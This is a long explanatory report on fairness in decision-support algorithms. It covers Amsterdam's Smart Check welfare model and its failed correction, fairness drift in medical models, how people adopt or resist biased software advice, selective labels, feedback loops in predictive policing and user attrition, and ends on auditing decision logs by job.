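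In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the proportion of each group that the model flagged wrongly. That share was 30 per cent higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent higher for men than for women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

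### Why the measures conflict

Whether the first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Among applicants with nothing wrong, non-Dutch people were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch people to be flagged. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken, so the Dutch were worse off by the false discovery rate.

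As with the call centre's software, the measures disagree because the groups had different base rates. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group with a positive label, here the people whose applications merited investigation. The other people, 1 − *p* of the group, are the only ones the model can flag wrongly, and it does so at the false positive rate *f*. The false positive share is therefore (1 − *p*)*f*, which means that

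*p* = 1 − (false positive share ÷ false positive rate).

This gives 1 − 13.70/25.86, or about 47 per cent, for Dutch applicants and 1 − 17.68/43.88, or about 60 per cent, for non-Dutch applicants.

Now let *t* be the detection rate, the share of people meriting investigation whom the model flags, and *d* the false discovery rate. The number of wrong flags for every right one is *d*/(1 − *d*), and it also equals (1 − *p*)*f* divided by *pt*. Rearranging gives

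*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × *t*.

If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate and the same detection rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

Based on these figures, the model detected about 44 per cent of the Dutch applicants who merited investigation. If it had had the same detection rate for non-Dutch applicants, and the Dutch false discovery rate of 39.60 per cent, their base rate of 60 per cent would still have produced a false positive rate of about 43 per cent, against 26 per cent for the Dutch. The difference in base rates is enough to produce almost the entire gap.

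The equation rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports concluded that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, which is more than the equation shows.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it regarded the false discovery rate as a measure of efficiency. But the base rates were 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, so a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants could be flagged wrongly. Equal false positive shares would therefore require a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, and a non-Dutch applicant with a faultless form would still be more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant with one.

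This analysis assumes that the labels are correct, which is open to dispute. The city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation, and Lighthouse Reports suggested that caseworkers may have been more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch people as worth investigating. Even a small error of that kind would change the comparison. Suppose that one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants with a positive label did not deserve it, that the model flagged these people as often as the rest, and that the Dutch labels were all correct. The base rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be 54 per cent instead of 60, and their false discovery rate would be about 40 per cent instead of 33. They had seemed better off than Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, and that difference would disappear.

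### The correction and the live pilot

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. It gave more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had merited investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to all other cases.

Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 50 of 100 Western applicants had merited investigation. Counting each of those 60 non-Western applicants as about 0.92 of a case, and each of the other 40 as 1.125, gives weighted totals of 55 who merited investigation and 45 who did not. Weights of 1.1 and 0.9 give the Western group the same totals. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an applicant merited investigation, so using another input as a proxy for nationality does not improve accuracy.

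Reweighting worked by the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth a closer look. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, a gap the city had not examined, and reweighting widened it.

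Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that reweighting might help migrants overall but leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, no better off. Buyl and De Bie describe the general problem, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. A system can select men and women equally often, and darker- and lighter-skinned people equally often, yet select darker-skinned women less often than others. There is soon too little data to test every combination, because two sexes, four age bands, three classes of nationality and three kinds of parental status already make 72 groups.

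The city used the reweighted model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports (the register entry gives April to July), and its flags now had consequences. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people. It increased the number of investigations but was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one.

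In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some of the team had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center story. The city returned to its caseworkers, whose errors also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

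### What is known about the reversal

Lighthouse Reports judged that the system flagged too many people because its threshold was too low for the live population, in which positive cases were much less common than in the training data. A rough calculation shows how far off the threshold could have been. In data where half the cases are positive, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. If only 7 per cent of live applicants merit investigation, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of even, and the same score means a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation rests on two uncertain assumptions, that 7 per cent is the true base rate and that applications with and without errors looked the same as they did in the training data.

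A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but the threshold does not explain why they fell on different people than before. Lighthouse Reports did not establish what caused this change.

Chance is one possible explanation. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model during the pilot, but the number of wrong flags in any one group was much smaller. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the women's rate would be about 22 per cent higher. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to flag either sex wrongly. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The figures themselves are also somewhat noisy. Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so its staff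 ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. Some of the reruns did not exactly reproduce the city's earlier results.

A second possible explanation is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers build and test a system and the data it processes in use. The two sets of data may differ in which people they cover, how the inputs represent those people's circumstances, or how often the outcome occurs. More than a year separated the applications in the first test from those in the pilot, and the training cases were already unrepresentative.

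Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens when only the base rates change. They assume that, within each group, people with a given outcome have the same range of inputs as before. The false positive rate and the detection rate then stay exactly where they were. The share of a group that the model flags is

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

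which changes with *p* unless *t* equals *f*, in other words unless the model is useless. Two groups with equal flag rates before the shift will therefore usually have unequal ones afterwards, and the false discovery rate moves as well. The same goes for Amsterdam's false positive share, (1 − *p*)*f*. Equal false positive rates would have survived a change in base rates, but the city had balanced a quantity that would not.

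Yet a simple fall in base rates does not explain the direction of the reversal. Suppose that reweighting had produced a false positive share of 15 per cent in both groups at the base rates of 47 and 60 per cent. If both base rates then dropped to 7 per cent, the share would rise to about 26 per cent for Dutch applicants and 35 per cent for the others, so the bias would again be against non-Dutch people. For the bias to be against Dutch applicants instead, the base rates would have had to change very differently in the two groups, or something else must have changed.

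The correction may have been too large for the 2023 applicants. This could have happened if the inputs distinguished migrants from others less sharply, or less misleadingly, in 2023 than in the earlier data. This explanation is conjecture, and it does not easily explain why the gap between men and women also reversed, since the city reweighted only by nationality. It is also possible that enforcement staff, who decide whether a flag counts as wrong, applied different standards in 2023. The pilot is good evidence that a correction that worked on old data did not carry over, but it offers little evidence of why.

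### Gaps that change from one site to another

Medical researchers have studied the same problem with better data. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 American cases. On other American cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points.

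To find out why, the researchers compared the two sets of data one element at a time, adjusting for differences in the others. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common and others less common. The images also differed. For one condition in older women, the typical American case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case had five. Because everything had shifted together, fairness on any standard measure was not guaranteed to carry over.

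Schrouff and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether a patient will spend more than three days in intensive care. They trained it on patients from general intensive care units at one Boston hospital and applied it to patients in two heart units at the same hospital. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but people aged 45 to 64 went from being among the worst served in the general units to among the best served in the heart units. An operator who compared only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

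The researchers then adjusted the predictions to give each age group the same error rates in the general units. In those units, the gap in accuracy fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the heart units it rose to 11.4. This is the closest parallel to the Amsterdam case in the medical literature cited here, and it shows that a correction can nearly eliminate a disparity in one population and increase it in another. Chance may have affected the Smart Check result, but it is less likely to explain this one, because the heart units supplied 10,442 patients.

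### Fairness drift

Gaps between groups can also change over time at a single site. Researchers call this fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance that drifts by different amounts in different groups. This matters for many patients because about 65 per cent of US hospitals use prediction tools, according to survey data cited in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026).

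*Emerging algorithmic bias*, by Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), is the most extensive study of how a model's fairness changes over time. They used records of 1,739,666 operations at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. With data from 2013, they trained three models, based on a well-known surgical risk calculator, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. Race was not an input. They then scored every operation from 2014 to 2023 and compared the results for Black and White patients, and for women and men, every three months. No doctor acted on these scores, so any drift came from changes in patients, care and records, not from the models' influence.

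The researchers ran two versions of each model. They left one as it was in 2013 and used a procedure that adjusted the other whenever an automatic check showed that calibration across all patients had worsened. The procedure adjusted the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times.

The results varied across the three models. In the unadjusted pneumonia model, false alarms became more common for both Black and White patients, but the increase was greater for Black patients. Adjusting the model improved results for both groups, but the new gap remained. The readmission model became less accurate overall, while its racial gaps stayed about the same. In all three models, men had more false alarms than women from the start, and the difference grew over the decade. Adjustment reduced this difference almost to its original size for readmissions,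 slowed its growth for deaths and had no effect on it for pneumonia.

The pneumonia model also shows that a gap between groups can narrow because the system got worse for one of them. Its calibration had been better for men than for women, but over the years it worsened for men and stayed the same for women. The adjustments then helped men more and widened the gap again. The narrower gap is not a good reason to keep the unadjusted version, since women gained nothing from it.

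Men accounted for 91 per cent of the operations, so the results for all patients together mostly reflected those for men. An operator who monitors only the average would miss most of what Davis and colleagues found. They call the study exploratory. They used a stricter test of significance than usual, but made so many comparisons that some of the trends may still be due to chance. They also excluded patients of other races because there were too few.

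### What better testing would have caught

The city could have found several of Smart Check's faults before the pilot. It knew that positive cases made up over half of the training data and that caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people, so it could have reset the threshold. It also had the data to discover that full-time parents fared worse, as Lighthouse Reports later did with the city's help. Other authorities checked far less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

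Testing by group can also uncover simple mistakes. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied an academic hospital's readmission model at a hospital that serves mainly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent on average, but by 15.4 per cent in a subgroup that made up 41.8 per cent of the patients. The researchers used a method that finds the patients for whom accuracy falls most and then the inputs responsible. They traced the problem to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. Once they corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. The new hospital could have found the fault before using the model on any patients by checking accuracy in subgroups as well as on average.

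A hospital can also learn in advance whether it needs a new model or only a new threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 133 models that classify medical images. In the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 models for chest X-rays showed a significant racial difference in how well it ranked patients by their likelihood of having a condition. The differences in error rates arose at the threshold that all groups shared. The researchers therefore advise checking the threshold for each group before retraining. But giving each group its own threshold could amount to disparate treatment.

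No analysis of Amsterdam's applications from 2021 could have shown how the reweighted model would perform in 2023. A trial on new applications in 2023 would probably have revealed the reversal, and the city could have run it without affecting applicants. It had tested its first model this way, with experts reviewing the flags and nobody being investigated as a result. Schrouff and colleagues recommend such a silent trial before a medical model influences care.

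Even a silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to a system's advice, and an assistant may behave differently in a test than in a realistic setting. A silent trial also covers only the conditions at the time it is run. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a change in the type of X-ray machine doubled the share of women whom the software recommended recalling for further tests. The researchers had tuned the software's threshold on data eight years older than the data in the live test. Better planning might have allowed for new equipment, but nobody could have planned for the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. Davis and colleagues recount that alerts from a model that warns of sepsis rose by 43 per cent in that period, and a hospital had to switch it off for a time. Only continuous monitoring can detect such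 changes, and it has to track each group separately to show which groups they affect.

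## How advice changes decisions, and decisions change the data

In most organisations that use decision-support systems, a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The reviewer may correct a biased recommendation, follow it, or add a bias of their own. The decision then enters the records used to train the next version of the software.

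### People who adopted the software's bias

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States, recruited online, screened CVs for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded how often White candidates were the majority of those chosen.

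Participants made their first choice without advice. In later rounds they saw recommendations that were presented as coming from an AI system but had been set by the researchers. Some recommendations were neutral. Others had a moderate racial bias, matching the level the researchers had measured in three real language models. The most extreme recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other.

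For well-paid jobs, participants without advice chose a White majority 49 per cent of the time. When moderately biased advice favoured White candidates 74 per cent of the time, participants did so 75 per cent of the time. The figure was 90 per cent when the advice favoured only White candidates and 9 per cent when it favoured only the other group.

Participants largely followed even the most one-sided advice, so the results support only a weak version of Wilson's claim, in the university's article, that people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious". Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 per cent less likely to choose a White majority for well-paid jobs when the advice favoured only the other group. Participants who took a test of unconscious associations before screening chose candidates who defied racial stereotypes about 13 per cent more often, but none of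 the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Participants in the experiment had little reason to resist the advice. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had little else to base their choice on, and no real jobs were at stake. A recruiter who can see that one candidate is much better might resist the advice more.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports laboratory experiments that tested whether biased software also changes the judgements people make before they see its answer. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it classified 65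 per cent of new groups as "more sad".

Fifty new participants then gave their own answer to each group of faces, saw the software's answer and could change theirs. Before using the software, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. By the last of six rounds with it, 61.4 per cent of their initial answers were "more sad". When other participants' answers replaced the software's, the bias did not grow.

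The software exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers used correct labels and switched 3 per cent of them to "more sad", the trained software had a bias of only 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time, because the most common label is always the best guess if the labels are unrelated to the faces. The same could happen with hiring records if managers' decisions were inconsistent as well as slightly biased.

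Glickman and Sharot also used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which depicted financial managers as White men in 85 per cent of its pictures. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. A control group who saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. In another task, accurate software made people's own judgements more accurate, so exposure to software is not harmful in itself. The researchers do not know how long these effects last. They also studied only one round of feedback and did not train a second system on the altered human answers.

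### Professionals who departed from the advice

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. A 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' decisions were less racially unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

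If the county had investigated every child with a high score, it would have investigated 67.9 per cent of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the White children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The workers actually investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. Some of the difference could arise because the county would have investigated more children of both races if it had followed the scores. But even under a much stricter rule, investigating only children in the top band of scores, it would have investigated 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of White children, a gap of 11.7 points.

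The gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so the workers kept the tool from widening it but barely narrowed it. The researchers also withdrew their earlier conclusion that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, because the corrected data pointed slightly the other way. Accuracy is hard to judge here because the tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, and an investigation can itself lead to that outcome.

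A comparison of the years before and after a tool arrives can also pick up the effects of other changes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in another American county. Teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. They could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for a random set of families, and did so in at least 73 per cent of the decisions about those families.

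Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The evidence on children's safety is somewhat stronger. A combined measure of harm, based on hospital records, was significantly lower for children whose teams had the tool, although those teams did not investigate more families overall.

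The teams investigated no more of the children with high scores than before, so they were not simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool saved them time on families' past records and let them focus on the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that using the score alone to decide which families to investigate would have led to worse results, including more unequal treatment of Hispanic and low-income children.

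### Advice that judges followed unevenly

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation that judges not demand money bail from anyone with a score below 14. The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

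The recommendation increased the share of defendants spared money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, after accounting for their exact scores. This difference arose mostly between judges, as those with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Fewer than 5 per cent of defendants are Black in over half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30 per cent are in a few. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

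Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges political cover, because a judge who followed official advice could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Judges in racially mixed counties may have expected less protection from it. The study does not test this motive directly, but the recommendation is unlikely to have changed decisions by giving judges new information, because the scores were already available. Some judges may have ignored the scores before 2011, but Albright estimates that judges had consulted the risk levels in about 81 per cent of cases. Adjusting for the rest reduces the effect near the threshold only from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

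In Kentucky, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about half, even though judges had many other things to consider. This weakens a common defence of biased software, that its output is only one of many inputs to a decision. Albright recounts that the company behind the health-care software studied by Obermeyer and colleagues made this defence, calling its recommendation "just one of many data elements".

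### Why the results differ

The table compares what people decided without the software, what the software alone would have decided, and what people decided with it. In Allegheny and Kentucky, the figures without software are from before the change. Kentucky's judges already had scores then, but no recommendations.

| Study and measure | People without the advice | Software alone | People with the advice |
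|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues: Black–White gap in investigations | 7.8 points | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Albright: White–Black gap in release without money bail | 1.4 points | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Wilson and colleagues: White majority chosen, moderate bias | 49% | 74% | 75% |
| Wilson and colleagues: White majority chosen, extreme bias | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| Glickman and Sharot: faces judged "more sad" | 49.9% | 65.3% | 61.4% |

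The gap in the child-welfare workers' decisions barely changed, while participants in the two laboratory studies adopted most or all of the software's bias. Kentucky's judges produced a larger gap than they had before, and larger than the recommendation alone would have produced.

One likely reason is that the child-welfare workers had information the software lacked, such as what the caller had just reported. Wilson's participants had almost no information to weigh against the advice. But extra information is not always enough, since the doctors in Obermeyer's study knew their patients and still corrected little of the software's bias.

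Knowing what a score measures may also help. Supervisors in Grimon and Mills's trial correctly recalled that the tool summarised a family's history and did not capture every risk. Their teams discussed each case, and the tool reduced inequality more in larger teams. Time pressure is a less convincing explanation, because those teams also had only minutes for each decision. None of these studies varied all the possible causes separately, so they cannot show which matters most.

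More accurate software does not necessarily prevent discrimination if the people using it are biased. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) shows this with a mathematical model. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20 per cent, and its loan officers unconsciously add 5 points for minority applicants. A minority applicant with a true risk of 17 per cent should get a loan, but even if the software correctly predicts 17 per cent, the officer treats it as 22 per cent and refuses.

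Now suppose the predictions are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 34 per cent of such applicants get a loan because the error lowers their predicted risk enough. If better software reduces the standard deviation to 1 point, only 2 per cent do, while the approval rate for White applicants with the same true risk rises from 73 per cent to almost 100.

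Greater precision helps minority applicants further from the threshold. At a true risk of 10 per cent, it removes a gap in approval rates of about 14 points. Whether discrimination rises overall therefore depends on how many applicants have risks just below the threshold. Khan's result is a theoretical possibility, not a measurement of what lenders do, and it assumes that the officers do not change their behaviour when the software improves.

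### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. A welfare agency finds errors only in the applications it investigates. This is called the selective labels problem, because the label is available only for people whom an earlier decision selected. The training data for Amsterdam's Smart Check had this problem.

Selective labels make some mistakes much harder to correct than others. Suppose that 5 per cent of borrowers in every group default, and that a lender refuses applicants from any group whose estimated default rate is above 10 per cent. It has had only 20 borrowers from one small group, and by bad luck three of them defaulted. Its estimate for the group is 15 per cent, so it stops lending to the group and gets no new data that could correct the estimate. If none of the 20 had defaulted, the lender would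 have underestimated the risk, but it would have kept lending, and later defaults would have corrected the estimate.

Chance alone would push the estimate above 10 per cent about one time in 13 with 20 past borrowers, but only about one time in a thousand with 200. The lender is therefore more likely to shut out a small group by mistake and never discover the error.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes. New York City assigns bail cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. The more lenient judges' cases show what happens when people whom a stricter judge would have jailed are released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used these differences between judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct before trial for White and Black defendants. They attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges'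 decisions, not to differences in risk.

### How accurate crime records can mislead

Selective labels can mislead a system even when every record is accurate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a model of software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. The model represents the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two areas.

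Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour. It receives no data about the other area that day. Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B. The researchers want patrols to match each area's share of crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4 per cent.

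If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the chance of adding a ball for A on the first day is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055. On average, B gets 52.4 per cent of the new balls, which is the right proportion. But as B's share of the urn grows, the officer goes there more often. If *b* is B's current share, its expected share of new balls is

0.11*b* ÷ [0.11*b* + 0.10(1 − *b*)].

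| B's share of the urn | B's share of new balls | B's share of new balls after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

Without the correction, B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the existing ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100 per cent, even though B has only slightly more crime. If the two areas had equal crime rates, the urn would not correct an unequal start. With 60 recorded crimes in one area and 40 in the other, 60 per cent of patrols would, on average, keep going to the first.

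In this simple model, with ten balls each at the start and average growth, B would reach 90 per cent only after hundreds of billions of recorded crimes. The process is much faster if the software discards old records, because new ones soon outnumber those that remain. In a simulation using data from Oakland, California, each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. When the area with the most recorded crime was paired with the second-highest area, the urn model ended up sending it all the patrols, although it should have received 56.7 per cent of them.

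The correction is to discard some records of the crimes that officers find, and to discard more in areas with more patrols. When the officer finds a crime in B, the software keeps the record with a probability equal to A's share of the urn, and vice versa. If B has 90 per cent of the balls, the chance of adding a ball for B is 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099. For A it is 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090. The ratio is 11 to 10, which matches the crime rates, and would be the same for any other split. Giving less weight to records from heavily patrolled areas would work similarly without discarding data.

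Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, since people can report them no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the example, B ends up with 53.6 per cent of patrols instead of 100, close to the correct 52.4. If discovered crimes carry 90 per cent of the weight, B gets 62.4 per cent. The distortion also grows when crime rates differ more. With rates of 10 and 30 per cent and equal weights, the second area should get 75 per cent of patrols but gets about 82.

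Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing product, and found that the same correction kept its predictions close to the assumed crime rates. But they assume that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much there is. The correction may not work if residents of one area distrust the police and report less, or if officers search people there more aggressively.

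### Users who leave

A system can also lose data because people stop using it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of speech recognition. If the software often misunderstands people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next version is then trained on fewer recordings of that accent and may understand it even less. The same could happen when a company trains an assistant on ratings from the users who remain.

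In their model, a group's size in the next round is

current users × share who stay + new users.

Suppose 1,000 new users from each of two groups, A and B, join every month, and the share of each group who leave each month equals the error rate for that group. If the error rate is 20 per cent for both, each group settles at 5,000 users, with 1,000 leaving and 1,000 joining every month. If group A then grows slightly larger by chance, developers who train each new version to minimise the average error will tend to favour A at B's expense.

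If the error rates end up at 10 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, A settles at 10,000 users and B at 2,000. The average error falls from 20 to 16.7 per cent, although the software has become much worse for B. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve because the group that the system serves badly is shrinking. A company that tracks only the average could mistake the loss of these users for an improvement in the software.

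An equal start does not always collapse like this. Let *k* be the number of groups, *s* the share of users who stay, and *s′* the rate at which that share changes as errors increase. Let *T* measure how strongly improving the software for one group makes it worse for another. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that when the groups begin with equal sizes and equal errors, the balance is unstable if

*T* > *k*(1 − *s*) ÷ |*s′*|.

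The balance is therefore more fragile when the groups need different things from the same software and when small increases in error drive many people away. In one of their examples, a system must choose one number for two groups, one best served by −1 and the other by +1. Zero is equally bad for both. Here *T* is 4, which exceeds the right-hand side of about 3.4, so a slight imbalance eventually pushes the system towards one group's preferred number.

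The researchers also tested software that suggests the next word while someone types. They trained versions on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Participants recruited online typed out tweets from one of the two sets and said whether they would keep using the software. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user groups would change. They did not follow anyone over time, and the participants were not necessarily typing in their own dialect.

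The remedy is a training method that gives extra weight to the examples on which the software does worst, and it requires no data on who belongs to which group. In the typing test, it raised the share of users assigned African-American English who would continue using the software from 70 to 85 per cent, with a small loss for the others. Hashimoto and colleagues warn against relying on it for loans or admissions, because the worst-served examples may not correspond to the groups that face discrimination. Deliberately corrupted data can also look like a badly served minority.

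### Evidence from real use, and when loops fade

The runaway policing loop and the shrinking user groups come from simulations that used some real data. Researchers do not always make this clear. Hashimoto and colleagues write that feedback loops "have been observed in predictive policing", but Ensign and colleagues build on a study that modelled what would happen if Oakland police used PredPol.

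The evidence is better for individual parts of the loop than for the whole. Judges in Kentucky changed real decisions in response to a recommendation, and Amsterdam trained its software on a selective set of past investigations. These cases make a loop plausible, but they do not show that a disparity grew through repeated retraining. Showing that would require following successive versions of a system and separating the effect of its decisions from other changes. Davis and colleagues found that gaps can change over a decade even when nobody acts on a model's scores, so a growing gap does not prove a feedback loop.

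A feedback loop is weaker when the outcome data do not depend on the decision. Grimon and Mills measured child safety with hospital records, which can reveal an injury whether or not a worker investigated the family. Foster care records would have been less suitable, because an investigation makes placement more likely. People can also weaken a loop by overriding the software's advice, which adds outcome records for cases the software would have passed over. This helps less if they make exceptions mainly for one group, because the new records will then be selective too.

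An organisation can also choose some cases at random. If the police in the urn model patrolled both areas equally often and learned only from those patrols, their records would reflect the true difference in crime. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses to find out who repays. Random investigations by a welfare agency would show how often unsuspected applicants make errors, but the burden would fall on the applicants, who would face bank checks and home visits even though nothing in their applications had raised concern.

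## Finding discrimination in the record of decisions

An organisation that uses a decision-support system usually logs who applied, each person's score and the decision. For some people, the log also includes what happened afterwards. An operator, regulator or outside researcher with access to the log can check it for discrimination in four steps: choose what to compare, find out or estimate who belongs to which group, test whether any gap is larger than chance would produce, and look for the cause.

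The data in the log limit which measures an audit can use. Selection rates can be calculated from the decisions alone, but calculating a false positive share also requires someone to find out which flags were wrong, as Amsterdam's experts did for Smart Check. Employers seldom have outcome data for rejected applicants, so audits of hiring software usually compare selection rates.

### Comparing job by job

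Suppose that one vendor's software screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job. The figures are invented.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

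The software fails the four-fifths rule for each job, but an auditor who combined the two jobs would find identical selection rates. At Berkeley, combining departments instead made a gap appear. For hiring, the Uniform Guidelines call for comparing rates separately for each job.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling had concealed gaps in real decisions. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average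 58 per cent of applicants, and the employer was unlikely to consider the rest.

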